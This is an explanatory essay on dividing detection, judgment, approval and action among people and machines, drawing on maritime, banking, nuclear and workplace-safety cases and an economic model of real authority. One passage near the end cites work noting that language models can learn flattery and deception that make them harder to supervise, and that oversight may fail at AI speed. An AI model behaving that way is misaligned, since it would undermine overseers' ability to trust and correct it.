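# Separating Perception from Action in Human-in-the-Loop Decisions

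## What is separated when one party perceives and another acts?

Organisations often split a consequential decision among several people or machines. One party detects a condition, another judges what it means, someone with authority approves a response, and someone carries it out. The practice is older than computing and is used in finance, transport, nuclear operations, medicine, policing and the armed forces. Sensors and software now do much of the detecting, which raises the question of how much control people have when they judge and act on a machine's report.

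A ship's lookout is a clear example. Under the U.S. Navy's *Lookout Training Handbook* (2005), a lookout watches one sector of sea or sky and reports everything seen or heard there to the officer of the deck, who is in charge of the watch. This includes floating rubbish, which may mean that another vessel has passed, discoloured water, which is a possible sign of shoals, and even hunches. The Navy tells lookouts not to delay a report while they try for a better look, because even a doubtful report gets more people looking at the object. The officer decides what the object is and whether to turn the ship.

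In the last minute before the Titanic struck its iceberg in April 1912, different men did the jobs of watching, deciding and steering. A little before 11.40 p.m., according to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Report*, a lookout in the crow's nest struck three blows on the gong, the accepted warning for something ahead, and then telephoned the bridge to say "Iceberg right ahead." William Murdoch, the first officer, who had taken over the ship at ten that evening, ordered the helm hard over. Quartermaster Robert Hichens, at the wheel, testified that he was enclosed in the wheelhouse and could see only his compass. His account opens *The Final Seconds before Collision*, a collection of the crew's testimony.

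The lookout here was the **perceiver**, the party that first detects or reports a condition. Murdoch was both the **evaluator**, who judges whether the report is true and what it means, and the **authoriser**, who has the right to approve or refuse a response. Hichens was the **actor**, who carries out the response. The gong, the telephone call and the shouted order were **handoffs**, in which a report passes from one role to the next, though its doubts and later corrections may be lost on the way. Real cases seldom divide this neatly, and historians still dispute whether Murdoch had seen the ice himself before the warning reached him.

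The lookout had the information, Murdoch had the right to decide, and Hichens had the wheel. Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. When one party has the information and another has the right to decide, formal and real authority can end up with different parties.

### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

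Engineers usually divide the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. This scheme comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

When a patient arrives in hospital, staff must check the medicines the patient already takes against those on the hospital's records. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of software for this job, maps the task onto the stages. Gathering the medication history is acquisition, spotting discrepancies is analysis, and working out what to do about them is selection. Updating the list or telling the care team would be implementation. A hospital could have software gather the history and leave the later stages to a pharmacist.

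The degree of automation is usually measured on a ten-level scale, reproduced in Cummings (2014), *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* At level one the computer offers no help. At level two it offers a full set of options, at level three a few, and at level four a single suggestion. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level seven upward it acts without waiting for approval, and the levels differ in what the human learns afterward, down to nothing at level ten. The scale was first developed for decision-making, and Cummings notes that Parasuraman and colleagues later extended the same levels to perception, cognition and action.

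*Algorithms in the court*, a survey study of automated judging, offers a workable scale for how much of the perceiving a computer does. At the low end, the computer gathers and displays information and offers the judge a filter. One step up, it also highlights what is relevant. At the high level, it filters and ranks what the judge sees, and at full automation it gathers, filters and ranks without displaying anything. Ranking involves some evaluation, so a judge who reads from the top of a ranked list has already received a view of what matters in the case, even if she carries out every later stage herself.

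The roles do not correspond exactly to the stages, because the stages divide the work rather than the parties doing it. No stage matches the authoriser. At level five, for example, the computer selects an option and a person approves or refuses it.

The scheme also has critics. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, trace a weakness of such scales to the model of a decision behind them, a single cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that comes from the American strategist John Boyd. Boyd put nearly all the complexity into orienting, or making sense of what one has observed. The scales mostly grade deciding and acting, while the failures that critics list, such as an operator losing track of the situation, are largely failures of orientation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to a fellow human-factors researcher, agree that models of this family may not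 describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four stages work well enough as labels for who does what, but they are less reliable for predicting how a particular operator will perform.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Perceiver | Evaluator | Authoriser and actor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person does everything | Officer of the watch | Same officer | Same officer | Bulk carrier with one officer on the bridge |
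| Two people divide the work | Lookout | Officer of the deck | Officer of the deck, through the helm | US Navy warship |
| A machine perceives; one person evaluates and acts | Engine sensors and warning light | Pilot | Same pilot | Engine fault in flight |
| A machine perceives; one person evaluates and another acts | Ship-tracking display | Deckhand on lookout | Chief officer | Fast utility vessel near a bulk carrier |
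| A machine does everything while a person watches | Aircraft sensors | Flight computer | Flight computer, with a pilot able to take over | Automatic landing |

The lone officer comes from the Nautical Institute's *Collision in daylight and good visibility, take 2* (2023). Visibility was good, so he kept the bridge of a bulk carrier by himself while the seaman who served as helmsman and lookout did other jobs on deck. (The autopilot was steering, so even this case is not purely human.) The ship collided with an offshore supply vessel. The American accident investigator, the NTSB, recorded that the bulk carrier assigned a seaman to every watch for lookout and helm duties. The work was formally divided between two people, but one person had all of it at the time of the collision, so an organisation chart is poor evidence of how the work is divided in practice.

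In Cummings's example, a pilot who sees the engine light looks up the right procedure in a manual, because there are far too many to memorise, and follows the steps. Evaluation still takes effort, because a single audible alert can indicate several different failures.

The Nautical Institute's *WATCHOUT Collision in clear sight* describes a utility vessel whose display showed an approaching bulk carrier. The deckhand noticed it but did not understand what he was seeing, and he expected the chief officer to act if there was any risk. The chief officer did not know the other ship was there. This left the deckhand to evaluate the risk, which nobody had trained him to do.

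Automatic landing is routine and, according to Cummings, far smoother and more precise than a human pilot's. It leaves the pilot with the kind of job that the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do."

A person can also make the decision while a machine does much of the acting. When US Airways flight 1549 lost both engines in 2009, the captain chose to come down in the Hudson River, and the flight computer trimmed the aircraft and calculated the ideal glide speed. In the reverse split, a machine perceives and people evaluate and act. This is an appealing compromise because it could combine a sensor's constant monitoring with a person's judgment. How well it does so depends on how much evaluating the person actually does.

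### In the loop and on the loop

A human is **in the loop** when the process cannot proceed without that person's input or approval. A human is **on the loop** when the process runs by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Both phrases have long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments in that debate also use the term "meaningful human control" for the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a system to be responsible for its outcomes.

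Usage has loosened as the phrases have spread. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "human in the loop" now covers both an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The system needs the annotator's labels, while the manager may never intervene. They propose asking what would happen without the person, instead of where the person stands in relation to a loop.

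A person's role is *constitutive*, and the person is in the loop, if the process can never produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. The role is *corrective*, and the person is on the loop, if the process produces a decision whenever nobody interferes, but the person could step in and prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive person to a gate and the corrective one to a switch. On the ten-level scale, the role changes from constitutive to corrective between levels five and six. If the human falls asleep, nothing happens at level five, but the action goes ahead at level six. Baum and Laux regard this as a change of kind, although it is only one more step on the scale.

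A compulsory signature is therefore a gate, even when signing is routine. Baum and Laux accept the awkward consequence that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without thinking, is fully in the loop but oversees nothing. To count as an overseer, a person must also be ready and well placed to monitor the process consciously and to step in where that would substantially reduce the risk. Conversely, an attentive watcher who finds nothing wrong and does nothing makes no causal difference to the decision at hand, although they would have resisted a bad one.

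People can also correct a system before, during or after it acts. A safety operator might watch a fleet of warehouse robots on camera and intervene in real time. Someone who reads the weekly logs and adjusts the settings can change only future decisions. People can also set limits in advance on what the system may do, and revise them as its behaviour becomes clear.

One person can hold several of these positions at once, so whether a human is in the loop depends on which decision is meant. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, and can influence the braking only by adjusting its thresholds beforehand.

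Whether a human is in the loop or overseeing it also depends on where someone draws the boundary of the process. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. She oversees the line from outside if the two are treated as separate, but she is a human in the loop if they are treated as one system. Management chooses how to describe the same factory, but the choice can affect how people run it. Authors also define "oversight" differently. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational measures taken before or during operation, and "oversight" for later review and for governance. A prepared supervisor who can veto decisions during operation therefore exercises control in their terms, but oversight in those of Baum and Laux.

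Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would prefer to stop describing decision systems as loops. They return to an early diagram of a remotely supervised robot, in which information flows from sensors to a controller, instructions flow back to the actuators, and a human can join the circuit to monitor or reprogram it. This is literally a loop, because the path returns to where it began. Steering a ship also forms a loop, since each turn changes the bearing that the lookout reports next. Decisions about people rarely do, because the information comes from many places and the outcome does not routinely return to them. For example, a judge who refuses parole after weighing a software-generated risk score has not completed a loop.

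The everyday meaning of "in the loop" adds to the confusion. Someone who asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop" wants to be informed and does not normally expect to act, whereas a control loop acts by default. Wilson and colleagues argue that this ambiguity lets vendors and commentators imply that a person has control when that person may only be receiving information. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They make an exception for systems that learn continuously from people's feedback, which do contain a real loop, but add that nobody designed those loops to provide oversight.

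Their objection is a stronger argument against the loop metaphor than against the distinction. Baum and Laux also think the spatial picture obscures more than it explains, and their test, whether a decision is still made when the person is removed, doesn't depend on the idea of a loop. But the test doesn't cover some things Wilson and colleagues want to know about any such arrangement, such as what the person can see and whether stepping in has any meaningful effect.

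### Errors, checks and divided duties

A **false alarm** is a report of a condition that is absent, and a **miss** is a failure to report one that is present. A lookout who reports a cloud bank as a ship has raised a false alarm, and one who fails to report an unlit fishing boat has missed it. The U.S. Navy asks lookouts to report even their faintest hunches and promises that no officer will reprimand them for a needless report, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

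**Separation of duties** is a rule that no single person may complete all the steps of a sensitive task. The clerk who enters a payment may not also release it. A **two-person rule** is stricter about timing because it requires two authorised people at once for an action or for access. A lookout gives the officer information but satisfies neither rule, because the officer can still turn the ship without waiting for a report.

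An **independent check** is one whose errors do not share a cause with the errors of the thing it checks. A second officer reading the same radar screen is a weak check on the radar, because a fault in the radar misleads both officers. A lookout on deck is a better check, and the U.S. Navy relies on lookouts to spot what radar misses in its blind spots.

A person who checks a machine's output can gradually lose their independence from it, even if they have their own eyes and training. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could in principle have reached the same judgment by other means from people whose judgment could not exist without the machine's representations. A radiologist who reviews a mammogram flagged by software, with the patient's history to hand, can still form her own view. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay can't see them when the overlay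 turns off. In their most uncomfortable example, an intensive care clinician has worked with an early-warning system for so long that her own sense of which patients are in danger follows its model. Even when she overrides the system, the judgment she checks it against comes partly from the system itself.

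## Why have institutions kept perceiving, approving and acting apart?

A bank has one clerk enter a payment and another release it because either of them might steal. A shipping company keeps its helmsman from doubling as the lookout because he can't watch a compass and the horizon at the same time. A rule that prevents theft may not help anyone pay attention, and the purpose of a rule largely determines which steps it has to separate.

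### Stopping theft: one payment, several people

In banks' basic arrangement, called maker-checker, one employee (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) compares it with the supporting documents, then approves or rejects it. The software holds the money until the checker approves. In a strict version, the checker can't edit the entry and has to send a wrong one back, since otherwise he could change the account number after everyone else had reviewed it.

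In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned this kind of bookkeeping practice into rules for computer systems. Military computer security dealt mainly with who could read secret data, but Clark and Wilson argued that companies care more about who can change their records. That October, professional societies and US government bodies sponsored a three-day meeting in response to their paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

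The Clark-Wilson model is easiest to follow through a single payment. Suppose a factory buys $40,000 worth of steel.

1. A buyer logs in and enters the purchase order. The system holds a list of which user may run which program on which records, and the buyer's entry covers orders only. She can't open the order file and type into it directly, because only approved programs can change protected records.
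2. The steel arrives. A warehouse clerk counts it and enters the count. The receiving program must either turn what he types into a valid record or reject it.
3. An accounts clerk enters the supplier's invoice.
4. A fourth employee runs the payment program, which compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice. If they agree, it pays the supplier and reduces the firm's cash and its debts by the same amount, so the books still balance.
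5. Each program adds an entry to a log that nobody can overwrite, with enough detail to reconstruct what happened.
6. From time to time an auditor checks that the records are consistent with one another and with the steel in the warehouse.

Clark and Wilson describe how an employee who could do every step of a purchase could order goods from a company that doesn't exist and then pay it. The books would balance, and only someone who went looking for the goods would notice. When different people do the steps, the thief needs accomplices. Whoever approves the programs and the list of users may not run those programs, because an administrator who could do both could assign herself every step.

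The warehouse clerk is the perceiver, the only one of the four employees who has seen the steel. The employee who approves the payment works entirely from documents, and it helps that these come from different people. In plain maker-checker, both clerks may be looking at the same forged invoice, in which case the checker will approve an accurate copy of a forgery. Collusion defeats either arrangement. A second person who deters thieves may or may not catch many honest mistakes.

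The model also relies heavily on the payment software being correct. Businesses change their software often, and someone has to approve the program again after each change. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a commercial product that many firms already used to protect financial transactions. They found that it followed a sensible policy, which included separation of duties, but still failed Clark and Wilson's rules. They also gave a real commercial example of *dynamic* separation, in which what a person may do depends on what has already happened. For instance, two clerks might both enter and approve payments, as long as neither approves a payment she entered. This is more convenient than giving each clerk a fixed job, and it still requires two people for every payment.

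Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after failing to separate trading from the settlement of trades. Nick Leeson ran both at its Singapore futures office, so he controlled the records that should have exposed his losses. He hid the losses in an error account until they exceeded £800 million.

### Managers who spend other people's money

Leeson's employers had a problem that economists find in every large organisation. The people who make decisions often don't bear most of the cost if those decisions go wrong. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) sets out to explain why such organisations survive, and divides a decision into four steps. *Initiation* is proposing a use of resources, *ratification* is choosing which proposals go ahead, *implementation* is carrying them out, and *monitoring* is measuring how well the people responsible did and rewarding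 them accordingly.

They call initiation and implementation together "decision management", and ratification and monitoring together "decision control". They claim that organisations protect the owners by keeping management and control apart. A plant manager proposes a new furnace, the board approves it, the manager has it built, and the board later reviews the results and sets her pay. She may control other decisions, such as those of her foremen. The separation requires only that no individual has exclusive management and control rights over the same decision.

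The plant manager both perceives the need for a furnace and acts on it. Fama and Jensen expect this because she has "specific information", meaning detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on to anyone else. Moving the proposal or the building work to someone in head office would waste that knowledge. An organisation can therefore protect itself against self-serving managers while letting the same person perceive and act, as long as someone else approves the proposal in between and reviews the results afterwards.

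Fama and Jensen also explain when firms do better without this separation. In a small firm, one or two people have nearly all the relevant knowledge, and a second person asked to ratify their decisions would know too little to judge them well. Such firms usually let the same people manage and control, and restrict ownership to them so that they bear the losses from their own mistakes. But the firm must then choose its decision-makers partly for their wealth and willingness to take risks, and they can't spread those risks by investing elsewhere. Law and accounting partnerships do something similar on each case, where a small team that knows the client makes most of the decisions and the partners share the liability. Small charities are also simple enough for one person to manage and control, but their managers have little of their own wealth at stake, so Fama and Jensen predict that even these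 charities will have a separate board.

Fama and Jensen's evidence is indirect. They find the same separation in corporations, partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits, and infer that it survives because it keeps costs down. They note that auditing textbooks recommend the same separation for clerks: the person who bills customers shouldn't receive or record their payments. The inference is sound only where organisations were free to do otherwise, and Fama and Jensen set aside cases of "fiat" at the outset. If a bank divides duties because its regulator insists, we learn little about whether the division pays for itself.

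### Keeping the watcher's attention free

Rules about lookouts assume that everybody is honest. The international code on seafarers' watchkeeping, which the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) reproduces, requires that a lookout be able to "give full attention to the keeping of a proper lookout" and prohibits undertaking or assigning other duties "which could interfere with that task." Under the same code, "the helmsperson shall not be considered to be the lookout while steering."

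The code allows two exceptions. On a small ship the person steering may keep the lookout if the steering position has a clear view all round and nothing there impairs night vision. By day the officer in charge may be the sole lookout if he has established "without doubt" that it is safe, has considered the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and can call someone to the bridge immediately. An officer alone on the bridge in daylight, like the one on the bulk carrier that hit a supply vessel, therefore isn't automatically breaking the code. It depends on whether one person can do both jobs properly in the conditions at the time.

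The code also warns that, with automatic steering, it is "highly dangerous" to let a situation reach the point where an officer without help has to break off the lookout to take emergency action. Someone who both watches and acts stops watching when he starts to act, which is often when a second hazard would do the most harm. A separate lookout can keep reporting while the officer turns the ship.

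Track workers in the United States have a stricter version of the rule. A watchman stands near a gang working on a line still open to trains and warns them when one is coming. Under the eCFR's *Railroad Workplace Safety* (1992), the online text of the federal rules, a watchman's "sole duty is to look out for approaching trains/on-track equipment" and to give at least fifteen seconds' warning. Watchmen must "devote full attention" to this, and their employer may not give them any other duties meanwhile.

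The fifteen seconds are a minimum, counted from when the last worker reaches a safe place. A train at 60 miles an hour covers 88 feet a second, or 1,320 feet in fifteen seconds. If the gang needs ten seconds to put down its tools and get clear, the watchman must see the train and sound the warning when it is at least 2,200 feet away. A watchman who helped with a bolt for a few seconds would use up much of that margin.

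The railway rules also require the watchman to warn workers with a signal they can detect over the noise of the job and without looking in any particular direction, and each worker must stay where the signal can reach them. A track worker who hears the horn leaves the track without anyone evaluating the warning first, because a needless interruption does far less harm than an undetected train. At sea, by contrast, an officer decides what a doubtful shape on the horizon might be. A lone track worker may both watch for trains and get out of the way, but only in narrowly defined circumstances.

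After a fatal accident involving track workers at Edgemont, South Dakota, the NTSB issued a safety alert repeating the advice that watchmen give their sole attention to approaching trains. The alert suggested that following this and related recommendations might have prevented the accident and similar ones, including accidents involving Amtrak and New York City Transit in 2016. This is the investigators' judgment about particular accidents and doesn't measure how much the rule reduces risk overall.

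When people work in confined spaces such as tanks and sewers, an attendant stays outside. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires that the attendant perform "no duties that might interfere with the attendant's primary duty to monitor and protect" the people inside. She keeps count of who is inside, watches for dangerous conditions, and looks for changes in the workers' behaviour that exposure to the hazard could cause. A separate watcher is also useful because a worker who is becoming confused from lack of oxygen may be the last to notice.

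The attendant has more authority than a ship's lookout. She can order everyone out on her own judgment, and must if she can no longer carry out all her duties safely. She may go in after a casualty only if the employer's programme allows it, she has the training and equipment for rescue, and another attendant has relieved her. The rule is also looser than the railway's, because it bars only duties that *might interfere*. One attendant may monitor several spaces if she can do it effectively. OSHA (2000), the US workplace safety agency, confirmed in a letter that, on the same condition, a trained attendant may also help a rescue team from outside during an entry rescue.

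### An engineer away from the controls

People with plenty of information sometimes create danger by misunderstanding it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. With more than a hundred alarms sounding, the operators misread the instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. Perception had largely worked, in that the readings needed to diagnose the leak were available in the control room, but evaluation had failed.

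The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by adding an evaluator, the shift technical advisor, to the shift. In its letter to plant operators, the NRC (1979) said the advisor would assess accidents as they happened and assess operating experience so that a plant could learn from earlier faults. Both functions needed people on site with "engineering competence". The advisor would counsel the shift supervisor and leave the controls to the operators. Operators in an emergency are busy with pumps and valves, and may keep acting on their first explanation after the readings have stopped fitting it. Someone with an engineering education who isn't operating the controls is better placed to ask whether the explanation is right.

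The commission's staff had doubts from the start about using an advisor to supply the two functions. After comments from the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety, they reconsidered, settled on the advisor as "the preferable short-term method" and invited plants to propose alternatives.

In 1985 the commission issued a policy statement that let plants give up the separate post. The NRC explained in a follow-up letter that a plant could either keep its approved advisor programme or combine the advisor's job with that of one of the senior licensed operators already required on shift. The NRC's *Issue 175* records that the commission encouraged the combined post.

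The engineer in the combined post now holds an operator's licence, knows the plant from running it, and has the authority to act on a diagnosis instead of having to persuade the supervisor. The control room still has her engineering knowledge, but she also has a senior operator's duties in an emergency, so how free she is from the operators' workload depends on how the plant divides the work. To keep her free to advise, the plant has to make sure that somebody else can take over those duties when she is needed.

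### From missile warning to launch

The American system for responding to a nuclear attack separates all four roles. If a missile left a silo in Russia, satellites would detect the heat of its engine within about a minute. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect it only several minutes later, once it had climbed above their horizon. Sunlight on a cloud might cause a false alarm from a satellite, which senses infrared light, but shouldn't cause one from a radar, which senses reflected radio waves. Officers therefore check whether these independent sensors agree, a practice they call dual phenomenology.

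The data go to officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado. They ask the sensor crews whether their equipment is working, compare the reports, and within a few minutes state how confident they are that an attack is under way. If they take the warning seriously, increasingly senior commanders join a conference call, and the president joins last.

The U.S. president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. He can consult advisers, but neither the defense secretary nor Congress has to agree. To give the order, he identifies himself to an officer at the Pentagon with a code from a card that he or an aide carries. The officer verifies that the caller is the president but has no role in judging whether the order is wise. The Pentagon then sends a short coded message to the launch crews. Several governments have committed to keeping artificial intelligence out of the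 decision to launch.

A Minuteman missile crew has two officers in an underground capsule. Both check a launch message against codes from a locked safe, and both have to agree that it is authentic. The message includes a code that the crew needs to unlock the missiles and doesn't otherwise have. The officers then turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. For an immediate launch, a crew in a second capsule has to do the same. This two-person rule prevents any one officer from launching a missile, and the unlocking code makes it hard for two officers to launch one without authorization.

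Missile crews don't see the warning data. They judge whether the order is genuine after others have judged whether the attack is real. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. The two-person rule applies to the crews and not to the president, so the system has several layers of protection against a rogue officer but much less against a president who is mistaken or has received a false warning.

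Protection against a false warning comes almost entirely from the evaluators. On 9 November 1979, for example, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and other US command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, found that none had detected anything, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. Data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. NORAD afterwards set up a separate facility for tests.

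The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. Early on 3 June, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed without any pattern, different command centres had different figures, and the sensors had again detected nothing. Three days later it happened again. Engineers traced the fault to a cheap computer chip in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other centres. The chip had been putting twos where there should have been zeros in the field for the number of missiles. Because the sensor data was correct and the error entered at the handoff, the officers found it by going back to the sensors.

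Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of an attack. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when the aide called back to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dates this to November 1979, although the hour fits the June alarm better. In October 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported that there had been 147 alarms in eighteen months serious enough for officers to assess as possible attacks. The officers dismissed them all, but in four cases the forces had already gone to a higher state of alert.

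The best-known evaluator was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer showed one missile launch from the United States and then four more, and rated the information highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he didn't trust it, and that ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm because the satellite system registered it as the flames of rocket engines.

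Petrov had no button and no authority to launch anything, though popular accounts sometimes say that he refused to press the button or decided not to launch. His job was to evaluate the warning and report it up the military chain of command to Yuri Andropov's leadership. If he had reported a real attack, others would still have had to believe him, and they could have waited for the radars. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations said that no leader would have considered launching on data from a single system. The mission had an interest in saying so, and nobody can know what Andropov's circle would have done at a time of such tension. Much of the detail also comes from Petrov himself, who said that he had been far from certain. He did control the report his superiors received, and he did not tell them that the false warning was real.

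### Protection and cost

| Design | Protects against | Cost in time | Cost in staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker-checker and Clark-Wilson | Theft by one employee | Each payment waits for the next person | At least two people for every payment |
| Separate ratification and monitoring | Managers who serve themselves at the owners' expense | Proposals wait for approval | Directors, auditors and senior managers |
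| Dedicated watcher | Hazards that a busy person would miss | Almost none, because the work goes on until there is a warning | One person who does no other work |
| Separate shift technical advisor | Misdiagnosis by an overloaded crew | Little, because the advisor works alongside the operators | One engineer on every shift |
| Nuclear warning and launch chain | False alarms from one sensor, and launch by a lone officer | Several minutes out of about thirty | Warning crews at all hours, and two officers in each launch capsule |

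Keeping a separate watcher can require more than one extra employee. A week has 168 hours, so a post staffed day and night takes more than four people working forty hours each, before allowing for holidays and training. Watching is also tiring, and NASA, which runs a confidential scheme for reporting close calls on the railways, advises employers to rotate watchmen. A track gang of three loses a third of its labour when one member keeps watch.

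This helps explain why so many of the rules have exceptions that let one person do two jobs. An officer may keep his own lookout by day, an attendant may watch several tanks, and a nuclear plant may let a senior operator also serve as its advisor. Each exception is reasonable in quiet conditions, when the second job takes little effort. But both jobs can become demanding in the same emergency, so an employer who uses one of these exceptions needs a quick way to bring in a second person. The seafarers' code explicitly makes this a condition of leaving an officer alone on the bridge.

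Delay does little harm in most of these cases. A supplier can usually wait a day for a payment, and a board can often postpone a decision on a furnace until its next meeting. But a missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take less than half that. Detection, assessment, the conference call and the crews' launch procedures must all fit into that time if the crews are to launch before the missiles arrive. Estimates of the time left for the president to decide are often below ten minutes. Another check on the warning would reduce the risk that he acts on a false alarm, but it would also leave him less time to think about a real one, unless he is prepared to wait until after the missiles have landed.

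## Who really decides when a machine perceives and a person signs?

Suppose a bank's software flags payments that look fraudulent, and an employee decides whether to freeze each account. The decision is formally hers, but if she has ten seconds for each flag and sees only the software's score, she will probably freeze nearly every account it flags, and the people who tuned the software will have decided most cases. Economists studied the same problem between bosses and subordinates in the 1990s, and their model helps explain when the person who signs off on a decision actually controls it.

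### The boss who signs

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) ask when someone has the right to decide (formal authority) without effective control over decisions (real authority). A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she won't if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

In their model, a boss employs a subordinate to find a project. The possible projects look identical until someone investigates them, and at least one is so bad that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly.

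1. Both investigate. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. Each can raise the probability by working harder.
2. If the subordinate has learned the answer, he recommends the project he likes best.
3. If the boss has learned it too, she ignores him and picks her own favourite.
4. If she hasn't, she accepts his recommendation, because it is better than nothing and much safer than a guess.
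5. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens.

The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the boss is informed 20 percent of the time and the subordinate 90 percent, the subordinate picks the project in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of cases, even though the boss has all the formal authority. The boss picks it in 20 percent of cases, and in the other 8 percent nothing happens.

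She may not lose much profit from this. Aghion and Tirole use α for the share of her best possible profit that she can expect from his favourite project. If α is 0.95, she gets about 88 percent of the profit she would make if her own favourite always went ahead, compared with 56 percent if α is 0.5.

The boss also chooses how hard to look. If her favourite project is worth *B*, she gains (1 − α*e*)*B* on average from being informed. With α at 0.95 and a subordinate who learns the answer half the time, that is about 53 percent of *B*. If he improves to 90 percent, her gain drops to about 15 percent. A boss with an excellent subordinate therefore has good reason to know less about his work, which means giving up real authority. This result assumes she is perfectly rational, so automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated report without adequate checking, would add to the effect.

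### Replacing the subordinate with a detector

The subordinate in the model has private interests and may recommend a project because it is easy or good for his career. A detector has no private interests, but people choose its training data, decide what counts as a positive case and set the threshold for raising a flag. A vendor that worries more about being blamed for missed fraud than about wasting a bank's time will set the threshold low. The relevant α is then the one between the bank and the vendor.

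Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes a similar problem with commercial language models. A company can change its prompts and procedures, but it can't undo the training the vendor used to steer the model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. Park tested one openly available model before and after such training, and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. The company's managers still sign the decisions and answer for them, but the vendor has limited which recommendations they can receive. Language models also complicate the idea that a machine has no agenda. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists flattery and deception among the behaviours that models can learn in training and that make them harder to supervise.

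In the model, anyone who investigates learns either the truth or nothing, and a subordinate who doesn't know the truth says so. A detector usually produces a score for every case and can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so its reviewer has to deal with false reports that the boss in the model never receives.

The subordinate also works harder when the boss is less likely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to give a boss slightly more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because they then expect their work to count. A detector performs the same whether or not anyone overrules it, so overloading its reviewer saves wages but doesn't improve the detector's work.

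Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give a subordinate more real authority while the boss keeps the formal right to decide.

| Condition | Effect on the boss | A person reviewing alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | She looks less closely at each proposal | More alerts in a shift leave less time for each |
| Urgency | She stops investigating sooner | A short deadline makes her likelier to accept the alert as it stands |
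| Several bosses | Each may leave the investigating to the others | Reviewers who share a queue may rely on one another |
| A reputation for restraint | She overrules only in important matters, so that subordinates keep trying | She may let minor alerts through, but the detector needs no encouragement |
| Better performance measurement | Bonuses bring his choices closer to hers, so she checks less | A good track record makes checking seem less worthwhile |

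Overload and urgency carry over most directly to machines, because they affect the person who signs and don't depend on the subordinate's motives. In the paper's treatment of urgency, the boss loses profit while she investigates, and if the product has a short life, delay soon costs her more than a mistake would. If she trusts the subordinate enough, she signs without checking. The president's few minutes after a missile warning are an extreme case of urgency.

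Software can make both conditions worse. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that monitoring may fail when AI systems act at unprecedented speed and scale. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adapts the management question of how many people one manager can supervise, asking how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

### The cases that never reach the reviewer

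The boss in the model at least knows there are projects to investigate, but a person who reviews a detector's flags may not know a case exists if the detector doesn't flag it.

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 cases, of which 10 are real frauds, tumours or intruders. It finds 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The reviewer receives about 109 flagged cases, 9 real and about 100 false, so roughly one in twelve is real. She never sees the tenth real case, which is among the 9,891 that the detector did not flag.

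Even a perfect reviewer can only reject the 100 false alarms and keep the 9 real cases, and one who makes mistakes may also reject a real case. In this arrangement the reviewer can correct false alarms but not misses, so the system never finds more real cases than the detector does.

Moving the threshold changes both numbers. The table adds a stricter and a looser setting, with invented but plausible figures, and assumes that one reviewer has eight hours for all the flags.

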